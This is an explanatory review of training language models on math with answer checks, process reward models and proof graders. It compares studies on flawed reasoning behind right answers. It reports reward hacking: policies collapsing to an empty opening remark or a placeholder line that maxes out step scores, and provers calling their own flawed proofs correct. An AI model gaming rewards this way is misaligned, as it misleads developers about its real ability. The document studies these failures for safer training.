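These are 2025 models, and proof-writing has improved a great deal since. According to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-5.5 reached 97% on two final-answer competitions, and models did well on the proofs in the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. The best model released before the 2025 olympiad scored just under 5% on its problems. But scores on proof competitions don't measure how often models reach right answers to other problems through bad reasoning.

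In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) give a more direct figure. They ran Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super 64 times on each of the 30 AIME 2026 problems, and a panel of four other models looked for defects in the reasoning traces. The panel found a defect in 505 (33%) of the 1,536 traces with right answers. These traces averaged 0.99 defects, including 0.17 that were fatal to the argument, compared with 4.86 and 2.31 for traces with wrong answers.

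The 33% is probably too high as an estimate of flawed positives. No person checked these verdicts, and when a similar panel judged olympiad solutions that people had labelled, about a fifth of the steps it flagged were fine. False alarms should make up a larger share of flags where real errors are rarer, as they are in traces with right answers. A trace is also rough working, so it can include mistakes that don't affect the final argument. Still, the panel's comments contained useful information. When the model retried 372 wrong-answer attempts that the panel had flagged, it got the right answer 181 times with the comments and 146 times when it saw only which steps the panel had flagged.

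### The case that answer rewards improve reasoning

The main argument for optimism comes from Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. Let a be the chance that valid reasoning ends in a right answer, b the chance that flawed reasoning does, and p the share of outputs with valid reasoning. In a large GRPO group, the average advantages are

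valid reasoning: (1 − p)(a − b)/σ

flawed reasoning: −p(a − b)/σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If a is greater than b, training makes valid reasoning more likely on average.

This is the earlier result about J, applied to the stricter target of valid reasoning. An answer checker used to detect valid reasoning has a false-positive rate of b and a false-negative rate of 1 − a, so its J is a − b. The result has the same weakness as before, because b is an average over all flawed outputs and can hide an exploitable error.

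Suppose half of a policy's outputs are valid, and that valid outputs reach the right answer with probability a = 0.9 and flawed ones with probability b = 0.3. Valid outputs then have an average advantage of +0.61 and flawed ones −0.61. But a shortcut that always reaches the right answer has an advantage of +0.82 every time, more than the average for valid outputs. Wen, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that training may reinforce biases that happen to produce right answers.

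Their experiments address a dispute about whether RLVR teaches models anything new. Researchers often report Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts gives the right answer. With enough attempts, a base model (one that hasn't yet had this training) often catches up with the trained version. Some researchers concluded that RLVR only makes the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find.

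Wen, Liu and colleagues argue that the base model catches up partly through flawed positives. Their alternative measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought (the reasoning trace) are correct. If D of G attempts meet both conditions, then

CoT-Pass@K = 1 − C(G − D, K) / C(G, K)

where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K items from n. Ordinary Pass@K uses the same formula but counts every right answer. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts, of which four have the right answer and only one of those has valid reasoning. Its Pass@8 is 96%, but its CoT-Pass@8 is 50%.

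One study compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by RLVR on mathematics. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, the base model caught up on Pass@K, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K at every K up to 1,024. The 2025 result is more convincing because those problems appeared after the base model's training data ended. The trained model's advantage was less clear on two easier sets, where the base model already found valid solutions within a few attempts, and it had no advantage on a set with many physics questions.

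The researchers used an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 to judge the reasoning. They ran it several times on each trace and checked some of its verdicts on the hardest problems by hand. This model is a weak judge of reasoning. When Dekoninck and colleagues tested it on competition proofs, its verdicts matched the human ones 70.7% of the time, while rejecting every proof would have matched them 64% of the time. However, those proofs were probably harder to judge than solutions to AIME problems.

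Some of the judge's errors would work against the researchers' conclusion. With 1,024 attempts, a problem counts as solved if the judge wrongly accepts even one solution, so a lenient judge would have helped the base model catch up. It would be more worrying if the judge preferred the trained model's style. Wen, Liu and colleagues required reasoning to be complete as well as accurate, and a judge could mark a brief but sound solution as incomplete.

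They also repeated the training themselves and tracked how the reasoning changed. The share of right answers with valid reasoning rose from the first steps on both easy and hard questions, but slowly. After 180 steps, the policy answered most of the easy training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial share of those answers still had flawed reasoning. On hard questions, accuracy rose faster than the share of right answers with valid reasoning.

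### Why flawed positives can help early and hurt later

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, found less improvement. Using Qwen3-32B to look for invalid steps, they found them in 20% to 40% of the right answers from three models that had not yet gone through their training. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with ordinary answer rewards, its accuracy rose steadily, but the share of its right answers with invalid steps stayed near 30%.

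This seems to conflict with the rising share of valid reasoning in the other study. Differences in the models and judges may fully explain the conflict, but a change in which questions the policy solves could also contribute. Ding and colleagues found that flawed positives were most common on questions a model rarely got right. Suppose the flawed share of right answers on easy questions falls from 30% to 20%, while the policy starts to solve hard questions with a flawed share of 50%. If the hard questions supply a third of all right answers, the overall flawed share is still 30%, despite the improvement on easy questions.

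When Ding and colleagues treated flawed positives as wrong answers from the start, the policy improved more slowly at first but ended up more accurate. Their method, Flawed-Aware Policy Optimization (FAPO), is meant to keep the faster early improvement that comes from rewarding flawed positives. It gives a reward of 1 for a sound solution, −1 for a wrong answer and, by default, 0 for a flawed positive. Whether a reward of 0 encourages or discourages a solution depends on the rewards for the rest of its group.

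The table shows the GRPO advantages for two invented groups of eight outputs. The early group has one flawed positive and seven wrong answers. The later group has four sound solutions, two flawed positives and two wrong answers.

| Output | Ordinary answer reward | Flawed positives treated as wrong | FAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early: flawed positive | +2.65 | 0 | +2.65 |
| Early: wrong answer | −0.38 | 0 | −0.38 |
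| Later: sound solution | +0.58 | +1.00 | +0.90 |
| Later: flawed positive | +0.58 | −1.00 | −0.30 |
| Later: wrong answer | −1.73 | −1.00 | −1.51 |

In the early group, only the flawed positive reaches the right answer. Treating it as wrong leaves the policy with nothing to learn from, while rewarding it makes its approach more likely. In the later group, the policy can already write sound solutions, but the ordinary reward scores flawed ones just as highly. Under FAPO, flawed positives have a negative advantage once sound solutions outnumber wrong answers.

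Running Qwen3-32B throughout training would have been too slow, so Ding and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on its labels to detect flawed positives. The extra checks added less than 20% to training time. The table compares 32-billion-parameter policies trained with ordinary rewards and with FAPO. GPQA-Diamond is a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

| | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA-Diamond |
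|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, ordinary reward | 38.9% | 29.5% | 51.0% |
| Accuracy, FAPO | 42.4% | 33.5% | 53.1% |
| Flawed share of right answers, ordinary reward | 15.5% | 10.9% | 45.7% |
| Flawed share of right answers, FAPO | 7.1% | 1.7% | 42.0% |

The gains in accuracy are the stronger evidence, because they don't depend on anyone's judgment of the steps. The fall in flawed answers is harder to interpret because it was measured with Qwen3-32B, and the detector used in training had learned from that same model. The policy may partly have learned to avoid the flaws that Qwen3-32B detects. People also checked 20 right answers from each policy on each benchmark. They found flaws in 15 of 60 answers with ordinary rewards and 9 of 60 with FAPO, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

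A stricter penalty for right answers with flawed reasoning may work better. In tests with a 7-billion-parameter policy, the score was 32.1 with ordinary rewards, 36.8 with the default penalty, and 39.6 with a penalty that took effect earlier, once there were half as many sound solutions as wrong answers. Penalties like these need a judge that can find a bad step, so they are subject to the errors of step-level scoring.

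### Multiple-choice questions make it worse

A policy that can't solve a problem will rarely guess an answer such as 7,294, but it will guess the right one of four options a quarter of the time. Suppose a policy reasons validly in 20% of its outputs and always answers those correctly. The table shows what happens if it guesses in the other 80%, assuming that a guess at an open question is right 2% of the time.

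| Format | Chance that a guess is right | Flawed share of right answers | J for valid reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open answer | 2% | 7% | 0.98 |
| Ten options | 10% | 29% | 0.90 |
| Four options | 25% | 50% | 0.75 |
| Two options | 50% | 67% | 0.50 |

Suppose a model answers four-option questions, reasoning validly to the right answer 20% of the time and guessing otherwise. It will guess right on another 20% (a quarter of the remaining 80%), so half of its right answers will come from flawed reasoning.

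Options that are obviously wrong add to the problem. Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, model the chance that flawed reasoning ends in the right option as

(1 − g)s + g/n

where n is the number of options, g is the weight on random guessing, and s is how strongly the policy favours the right option for other bad reasons, such as eliminating silly alternatives. If g is 0.5 and s is 0.75, the chance with four options is 50%, the same as for blind guessing between two.

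The results from Ding and colleagues fit this pattern. With ordinary rewards, 45.7% of right answers had flawed reasoning on the multiple-choice science questions, compared with 15.5% and 10.9% on the two AIME sets. The subjects also differ, so the format may not explain the whole gap.

Some developers therefore drop multiple-choice questions or rewrite them as open ones. Guo and colleagues tried to improve the wrong options instead. They trained models on questions cut to two options and tested them on ten-option questions. A Qwen model scored 39.9% when trained with the wrong option that models found least tempting, 46.7% with a random wrong option and 47.0% with the most tempting one. The corresponding scores for a Llama model were 49.4%, 52.4% and 53.2%. Avoiding the least tempting options therefore mattered more than finding the most tempting ones.

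Adding options during training helped less consistently than we would expect from the guessing rates. Models did best when training and test questions had the same number of options, perhaps because they had adapted to that number. Guo and colleagues then had models repeatedly rewrite the wrong options to make them harder to eliminate, which raised average accuracy on medical benchmarks by about three points. They measured only accuracy, so the gain doesn't show how much the reasoning improved.

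### When the reasoning stops mattering

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) argue against relying on answer rewards in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. They ask whether a reasoning trace affects the model's answer and whether someone else could get an answer from it.

To measure the first, causal importance of reasoning (CIR), they cut the trace off after k tokens and make the model answer at once. Let pₖ be the probability it then gives to its original answer, and p_T the probability after the full trace of T tokens. Then

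CIR = (1/T) Σ JS(pₖ, p_T), summed over k from 1 to T

where JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are. Here, each distribution has two outcomes, the original answer or any other. If the model is as sure of its answer after the first few words as at the end, CIR is close to zero.

For the second measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), they delete the answer from the trace and ask another model, GPT-4o-mini, to follow the remaining steps. It does this once with the original question and once without it:

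SR = 1 if the two answers match, and 0 if they don't

A high average suggests that the trace contains enough information to determine an answer without the question.

Yu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on each of 40 tasks, including geometry, small sudoku puzzles and matrix manipulation. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR fell on 17. On 18 tasks, CIR ended below 0.1, so the model had nearly settled on its answer before it wrote any reasoning. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

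This is probably because the model could do many of these tasks without written reasoning. To test this, the researchers trained it again on the same tasks but made it answer immediately. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the version that answered immediately was about five points more accurate on average. On the other tasks, the version that reasoned first was 18 points more accurate. In an extreme case, a Llama model trained on a number puzzle ended up writing only "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from its instructions, before each answer.

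On the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, however, CIR rose from 0.23 to 0.51, SR from 0.23 to 0.42 and accuracy from 11% to 56%. Accuracy therefore gained 45 points, so the 50-point figure is a pattern in one set of tasks and not a strict threshold.

Yu and colleagues tested two remedies. One was to train the model, before reinforcement learning, to imitate a few examples of reasoning written by OpenAI's o3-mini, without the final answers. They tried this on eight tasks where both measures had been close to zero. With 64 examples, CIR was about 0.4 by the end of reinforcement learning, up from 0.05 without examples, and SR was about 0.65, up from less than 0.1. Accuracy rose from about 30% without examples to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets.

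The other remedy needs no examples and adds the CIR or SR score to the ordinary reward for a right answer. Rewarding either measure generally raised both, and accuracy stayed about the same. A policy could raise SR by copying the question into its trace, but SR still rose when the researchers removed any restatement of the question before scoring. A policy might also raise CIR by delaying its decision. However, a separate model found more concrete steps and calculations in the traces after this training, which suggests that the gains didn't come only from these shortcuts.

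### What counts as sound reasoning?

Much of the disagreement between the optimistic and pessimistic studies comes from measuring different things. Wen, Liu and colleagues, and Ding and colleagues, check whether the reasoning steps are valid. Yu and colleagues use two measures, neither of which tests validity. In the problem about the car's average speed, these measures can give different results even when every output reaches the right answer of 40 km/h.

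| How the policy answers | Valid steps? | Sufficiency | Causal importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works out the correct times and divides | Yes | High | High |
| Remembers "40", then writes the same correct steps | Yes | High | Near zero |
| Swaps the two times, which still add up to 3 hours | No | High | High |
| Writes "reasoning process here", then 40 | No steps | Low | Near zero |

We expect these scores but have not measured them. CoT-Pass@K would accept the first two outputs, even though the steps in the second played no part in finding the answer. The third would score high on both sufficiency and causal importance, even though two of its steps are false. Validity matters most to a developer who wants to catch mathematical errors, while one who wants to learn how the model reached its answer also needs to measure causal importance.

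The studies also used different tasks. A policy can learn to rotate a small grid without writing anything useful, but it probably can't learn to solve hard competition problems that way. On hard mathematics, where the studies overlap, Wen, Liu and colleagues found that answer rewards improved the reasoning by their own measures, as did Yu and colleagues by theirs.

The two studies that both measure whether steps are valid still disagree about whether the share of right answers with flawed steps falls during ordinary training. Changing the definition can't settle that. The same judge, preferably a human expert, would need to grade traces from both training runs and compare results on the same questions at the start and end of training.

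## Is it more reliable to reward each step?

Scoring each step makes it possible to penalise a bad step in a solution that ends correctly, which an answer checker can't do. Step scores work well for choosing among solutions a model has already written, but they are much less reliable as a reward for training. In one test, policies trained only on step scores earned high rewards but solved almost no problems. Step scores seem safer when the policy also has to get the answer right, or when the steps can be checked against a worked solution.

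### Where step labels come from

A process reward model learns from solutions in which each step has a label. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, got their labels from people. Annotators read a grade-school problem, its reference solution and a model's solution, then marked the first step with a major mistake, meaning a step that was false or that the model would have to undo to reach the right solution. The steps before it counted as correct, and that step and all later ones counted as incorrect. The team dropped about a fifth of the data because annotators disagreed too often or the problems were ambiguous, which left 9,856 labels from 1,560 solutions.

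Human labels are expensive, so developers often use software to estimate them. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes the usual method, called Monte Carlo estimation. The software cuts off a solution after a given step and has a model finish it many times. The step's score is the share of these continuations that reach the right answer. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) used this method to build a training set without human annotators.

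The two methods measure different things. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a step's correctness from its value, which is how likely it is to lead to the right answer. In the problem about the car's average speed, suppose a solution starts with the false claim that the first leg, 60 km at 30 km/h, takes one hour, and a model completes it eight times. If the model corrects the mistake in five completions and makes a second mistake that cancels it in another, six reach the right answer and the false step scores 6/8, or 0.75. On a hard problem, a valid first step might score only 1/8 because the model rarely reaches the right answer from there. Value labels therefore share a weakness with answer checkers, since both score reasoning by the final answers it leads to.

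*Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) avoids this by using symbolic logic software to build faulty chains of reasoning in which the position of the first error is known. The paper reports that process reward models still have difficulty finding the first error.

### Turning step scores into one reward

Developers often combine the step scores into one score for the whole solution by taking the last score, the product or the lowest score. Suppose a process reward model gives these scores to a solution with one bad step.

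| Step | Score |
|---|---|
| The first leg takes 60/30 = 2 hours | 0.95 |
| The second leg takes 60/60 = 1 hour | 0.95 |
| The total time is 2 + 1 = 4 hours | 0.10 |
| The total distance is 120 km | 0.95 |
| The average speed is 120/4 = 30 km/h | 0.95 |

The last score is 0.95, the product is 0.95⁴ × 0.10 = 0.08, and the minimum is 0.10. The last score is high despite the error because this model scored each step separately, and 120/4 really is 30. The last score would be more useful with a model that estimates whether the whole solution will succeed, because the bad third step should then lower the scores of later steps.

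Here is how the three rules treat this solution and three others.

| Solution | Last | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five sound steps, each scoring 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| The same, but with one step at 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Twenty sound steps, each scoring 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.95 |
| One harmless opening remark, scoring 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

If we treat the scores as independent probabilities, their product is the probability that every step is correct, so it favours short solutions. The last row shows a bigger problem, which is that a remark that attempts nothing contains no errors and scores higher than every real solution under all three rules.

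### The early comparisons

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind used a 70-billion-parameter model and grade-school word problems to compare rewarding right answers with several methods that drew on information about the steps. For each problem, the model wrote 96 solutions and then chose one, either by majority vote or with a reward model. Some reward models learned from answer labels and others from human step labels. For each system, raters also checked 200 solutions with right answers for bad steps.

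| Training | How the system chose a solution | Wrong answers | Right answers with a bad step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitated human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Rewarded for right answers | Reward model (answer labels) | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitated human solutions | Reward model (answer labels) | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitated human solutions | Reward model (step labels) | 14.1% | 3.5% |
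| Imitation, then reward model (answer labels) | The same reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then reward model (step labels) | The same reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The first two rows show the study's best-known result. The model rewarded for correct answers was about as accurate as the one trained to imitate human solutions, but it reached more of its right answers through bad steps. In one solution, to a problem about face masks, it wrote that "there are 2 days in a day".

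Human step labels made little difference. Replacing answer labels with step labels reduced the share of right answers with a bad step from 4.4% to 3.5%, a difference of about two solutions in 200. The reward model trained on answer labels had partly learned to judge steps. Its scores agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time and with the answer labels it was trained on 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step was easier for it than working out the answer. They warn that this may not hold in fields other than mathematics, where a bad process can more easily produce a result that people like.

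The raters often disagreed about which solutions had bad steps. For the system in the first row, at least one rater found a bad step in 31.7% of the solutions with right answers, but both did in only 7.9%, about a quarter as many.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) made a stronger case for step labels. The OpenAI team collected PRM800K, about 800,000 human step labels on 75,000 solutions to competition problems. Labellers knew the right answer but didn't see a worked solution, and in the main phase they stopped at the first bad step. The team mostly gave them solutions that its current reward model scored highly but that ended in a wrong answer, because these exposed the model's mistakes.

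To test the finished reward model, the researchers had a version of GPT-4 write 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems, and the reward model picked the best one. Its choice had the right answer 78.2% of the time when it multiplied the step scores and 77.6% when it used the minimum, so the rule hardly mattered here. On science and mathematics exams released after the models' training data ended, picking from 100 solutions gave these results:

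| Method of choosing | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Process reward model | 72.9% |
| Reward model trained on answers | 63.8% |
| Majority vote | 61.3% |

These two reward models were trained on different solutions. For a fairer comparison, the team trained smaller models on identical solutions, using the large process reward model instead of human labellers to provide the labels. The models trained on step labels did better at every amount of data.

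Lightman and colleagues showed that process reward models are good at choosing solutions, but they never trained a policy on these scores, so they did not test whether the models are safe to use as rewards. They also graded the chosen solutions only by their final answers, so their results don't show how many had valid steps.

The reward model also missed some subtle errors. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with the same five coloured balls. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the question is how likely the bags are to match again. The reward model accepted the solution's count of five ways out of 30, but there are ten, because Bob's bag holds two balls of the colour Alice moved.

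Some of the human labels were wrong too. *DeepSeekMath* estimates that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K are incorrect, but its only source is a comment on the dataset's GitHub page. Gupta and Joshi repeat the figure but cite *DeepSeekMath*, so theirs is not a separate estimate. The figure is plausible, though, because labellers could join the main phase after matching the researchers' labels on 75% of 30 test questions.

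### Why DeepSeek-R1 used rules instead

*DeepSeekMath* reported that scoring each step trained a small model better than giving one score at the end. Less than a year later, DeepSeek used neither kind of trained reward model for R1's reasoning, partly because of reward hacking and the resources needed for retraining. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which traces how several research projects developed, notes that DeepSeek tried process rewards early on and also found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to tell whether an intermediate step was correct.

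Both problems are worse for reasoning models. Lightman and colleagues had trained their model to write one step per line. On a set of 2024 competition problems, *DeepSeek-R1* reports an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem, in which the model often checks its work, backtracks and tries another approach. If the reward is the lowest step score, a trace loses credit for trying an idea that fails, even if the model notices and recovers. Liu and colleagues describe methods that merge neighbouring steps or divide the text according to the model's confidence, but however the text is divided, someone still has to decide whether a mistake that the model later corrects should count against it. Another option is to have a trained grader read the whole proof.

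Process rewards can improve a model in training, despite DeepSeek's experience. In *Math-Shepherd*, reinforcement learning with step scores raised a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model from 77.9% to 84.1% on grade-school problems and from 28.6% to 33.0% on competition problems. Using the process reward model to choose among the trained model's solutions then raised the scores to 89.1% and 43.5%. On the competition problems, choosing solutions added more than twice as much as training did (10.5 points against 4.4).

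Longer training can be riskier. Gupta and Joshi report that a process reward model that isn't updated becomes less accurate as reinforcement learning changes the policy. They also describe a 1.5-billion-parameter policy whose accuracy on grade-school problems fell from 71.1% to 31.2% when a process reward model supplied its reward.

### When step scores are the only reward

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tested how easily a policy can exploit process reward models. They first edited solutions and measured how the scores changed. Four kinds of edit changed only the wording or order, so they should not change a good reward model's scores. The other four damaged the logic or its link to the question. The table gives the average change in score for two 7-billion-parameter models, on a scale from 0 to 1.

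| Edit | Qwen model | Skywork model |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the solution | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Make it wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Make it shorter | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reorder text within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Swap in an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Add an unfounded assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

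Style barely affected either model's scores, which is an improvement on many preference reward models. Their scores responded inconsistently to flawed logic. Unfounded assumptions barely changed the Skywork model's scores, and neither model's scores fell much when the solution answered a different question. The paper describes Skywork as reliably catching these swapped questions and Qwen as missing them, but its averages show a larger drop for Qwen. The averages may also understate how well the models detect damage, because the solutions came from a benchmark that includes faulty ones, and a score that is already low can't fall far.

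Tiwari and colleagues also searched for strings of text that raise the scores of flawed solutions. The strings worked very well on a small Skywork model but poorly or not at all on the two larger models.

They then used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy on problems from the 2024 AIME competition, with scores from a process reward model as the only reward. With the small Skywork reward model, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3% to 4%. With the Qwen reward model, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The paper's summary reports rewards above 0.9 and accuracy below 4%, but its text and charts show the Skywork reward only above 0.8.

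The two policies exploited their rewards differently. The Skywork run produced elaborate but flawed solutions. In the Qwen run, every output became "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The Qwen reward model looks for the first wrong step, and Tiwari and colleagues take the minimum of its scores, so an output with no wrong step gets the top score. This model had resisted the search for strings that raise its score, so passing that kind of test doesn't show that a reward model is safe to train on.

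The researchers rephrased the Skywork policy's solutions to new problems, without changing the mathematics, to find out how much of the policy's gain came from style.

| Solutions | Average score |
|---|---|
| Untrained policy | 0.246 |
| Trained policy | 0.641 |
| Trained policy, rephrased | 0.472 |

Rephrasing removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The remaining 57% isn't evidence of better reasoning, since accuracy stayed near zero during training. Rephrasing had lowered the larger Skywork model's scores by only 0.02 on ordinary solutions. The models differ in size, but the contrast suggests that a reward model's scores can appear unaffected by style until a policy learns which style scores higher.

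The experiment was a harsh test, however, because AIME problems are far too hard for a policy this small, so it could hardly raise its reward by solving them. The same problem weakened the study in which policies learned to mislead human readers. This policy would also have learned very little from an accurate answer checker, because most groups would contain no right answer, but the checker wouldn't have rewarded empty text. The researchers trained one small policy against two reward models, which is too few to show how often such failures happen. The collapse that Gupta and Joshi describe is important because that policy could already solve most of its problems.

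### Mixing step and answer rewards

If step scores alone are risky, a developer could combine them with an answer check. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, tried several mixtures with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and grade-school problems. They didn't use a process reward model. Their program compared the policy's intermediate calculations with those in a worked solution, and the step reward was the share that matched, with a penalty for writing far too many steps. The total reward was

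R = λ × (share of steps that match) + (1 − λ) × (1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0)

With λ = 0.9, a solution with the right answer and half its steps matching earns 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.55.

| Weight on steps (λ) | Accuracy | Valid reasoning (45 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (steps only) | 63.7% | 22% |
| 0.9 | 61.1% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 57.4% | – |
| 0.1 | 49.3% | – |
| 0 (answer only) | 53.8% | 40% |

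Rewarding steps alone gave the highest accuracy but the lowest share of valid reasoning. This contradicts the claim in the paper's summary that step rewards lead to more valid steps. The policy trained only on steps tended to write long solutions that repeated or contradicted themselves, which the reward allowed because it checked each calculation separately. Adding a 10% weight on the answer lowered accuracy by 2.6 points and came with far more valid reasoning.

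Palandye and colleagues trained each policy only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance, including the odd result that a 10% weight on steps did worse than none. With 45 questions, the gap between 22% and 40% could also be due to chance, but the gap between 22% and 60% is probably too large.

The step reward probably worked better here than in the study by Tiwari and colleagues because it relied on a worked solution and the policy could solve the problems. An opening remark would earn no reward because it contains no calculations that match the worked solution. In grade-school problems, the last calculation also usually gives the answer, so even the "steps only" reward partly checked the answer. However, the step reward needs a worked solution for every problem and may reject a valid method that uses different calculations.

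### Using step scores only under conditions

*VeriGate* (2026) uses a verifier to control when step scores affect GRPO training. It argues that process reward models are problematic as the main reward because policies can exploit these models' systematic mistakes.

The invented example in the table shows why rewarding steps only when the answer is right can be safer than using a weighted average. The "average" reward weights an answer check and a step score equally. The "conditional" reward is zero for a wrong answer and 1 plus a fifth of the step score for a right one. The example does not use the formula from *VeriGate*.

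| Output | Step score | Average | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, sound steps | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.18 |
| Right answer, one bad step | 0.10 | 0.55 | 1.02 |
| Wrong answer, fluent steps | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Opening remark only | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0 |

Both rewards rank the sound solution highest. But on a hard question, the policy may produce only outputs like the last two. The average reward then ranks the opening remark higher, as the step score alone would. The conditional reward gives both outputs zero, so the policy learns nothing from the question. This prevents this kind of hacking but loses the main benefit of step scores, guidance on problems the policy can't yet solve.

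The conditional reward uses the step score only to break ties between right answers, much as the penalty for flawed positives does. Even a tie-breaker can have a large effect under GRPO, which divides by the spread of the rewards and so turns a tiny bonus into a large advantage when the outputs are otherwise equal, as in the example of answers written as lists. Gupta and Joshi describe a variant, Dr. GRPO, that skips this division. If four of 16 right answers use a phrase that adds 0.1 to the reward, Dr. GRPO gives those four an advantage of only +0.075 and the others −0.025. Both are small compared with the gap of at least 1 between right and wrong answers.

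Step scores are easier to trust when no policy trains on them. Liu and colleagues conclude in their survey that process reward models often beat outcome reward models at choosing or searching for solutions, if reliable step scores are available. They find the advantage less clear in reinforcement learning, where outcome rewards sometimes do better. A process reward model can still pick a bad solution when choosing among finished ones, but the policy doesn't learn to write more like it.

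Uesato and colleagues also used step scores to let the system decline a question when its chosen solution scored poorly. When it answered every question, 14.1% of its answers were wrong. When it declined the 30% of questions with the lowest scores, 2.7% of the remaining answers were wrong. Out of 100 questions, this filter removed about 12 of the 14 wrong answers and about 18 of the 86 right ones, which gives a false-positive rate of 13%, a false-negative rate of 21% and a J of 0.66. Rejecting a fifth of the right answers is acceptable if a person can handle the declined questions.

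A model can also use the scores to decide where to try again. *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (2026) trains a process reward model to find the weakest step in a solution. The model solving the problem then keeps everything before that step and rewrites the rest. If the process reward model flags a sound step by mistake, the main downside is an unnecessary rewrite, although the new version could be worse than the original.

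## Can trained graders replace experts on proofs and open-ended answers?

A trained grader is a language model that reads a whole proof or essay and scores it, as an expert would. When competition proofs are graded only pass or fail, the best models agree with experts about as often as experts agree with each other. They are less reliable at giving partial credit and at judging difficult university-level proofs. Several leading models accept more than half of the invalid proofs at that level. In medicine, science and writing, the grader usually follows a rubric, and training a model on its scores can make the model's answers worse even if the grader applies the rubric correctly.

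### Training a grader of proofs

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how to train a proof grader and use it as a reward. A model wrote candidate proofs for 17,503 competition problems that require a proof, and mathematical experts scored a sample of the proofs. They gave 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 to a proof with a fatal error or critical gap.

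The team then trained a verifier, which reads a problem and a proof without a reference solution, lists the flaws it finds and predicts the expert's score. If the expert's score is s and the predicted score is s′, the verifier's reward is

R_format × R_score, where R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

R_format is 1 if the output has the required layout and 0 otherwise. A grader that predicts 0.5 for a proof the expert scored 0 earns 0.5.

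This reward ignores the list of flaws, so a verifier can earn full reward for giving a flawed proof the right score even if the flaws it reports don't exist. Model judges often reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. In *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of invalid university-level proofs, but only 55.1% when counting just the rejections whose reasons matched the experts'.

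DeepSeek's remedy is a second grader, the meta-verifier, which checks whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score. Experts graded a set of the verifier's reports, and the meta-verifier learned to predict their grades. Its score, R_meta, then became part of the verifier's reward:

R_V = R_format × R_score × R_meta

A correct score justified by invented flaws can now receive no reward. The average quality of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the predicted scores remained as accurate as before. However, the meta-verifier measured that quality, so some of the gain may come from the verifier learning what the meta-verifier accepts.

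Kong and colleagues provide a more independent test. When they rewarded a verifier only for correct verdicts, it rejected 67.3% of invalid proofs. When they also rewarded sound reasons, it rejected 72.1% and accepted about the same share of valid proofs as before. The test set had only 94 proofs, so the difference could be due to chance.

### Rewarding the prover

The verifier's score can serve directly as the reward for a prover, the model that writes the proofs. But when Shao and colleagues asked the prover to write a proof and assess it in the same output, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore made the self-assessment part of the reward. For a proof Y and a self-assessment Z,

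R = R_format × (0.76 R_Y + 0.24 R_Z)

R_Z = (1 − |s′ − s|) × R_meta(Z)

R_Y and s are both the verifier's score for the proof, and s′ is the score the prover gives itself. The table shows the reward in six cases, assuming a correct layout and a meta-verification score of 1.

| Verifier's score | Prover's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
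| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

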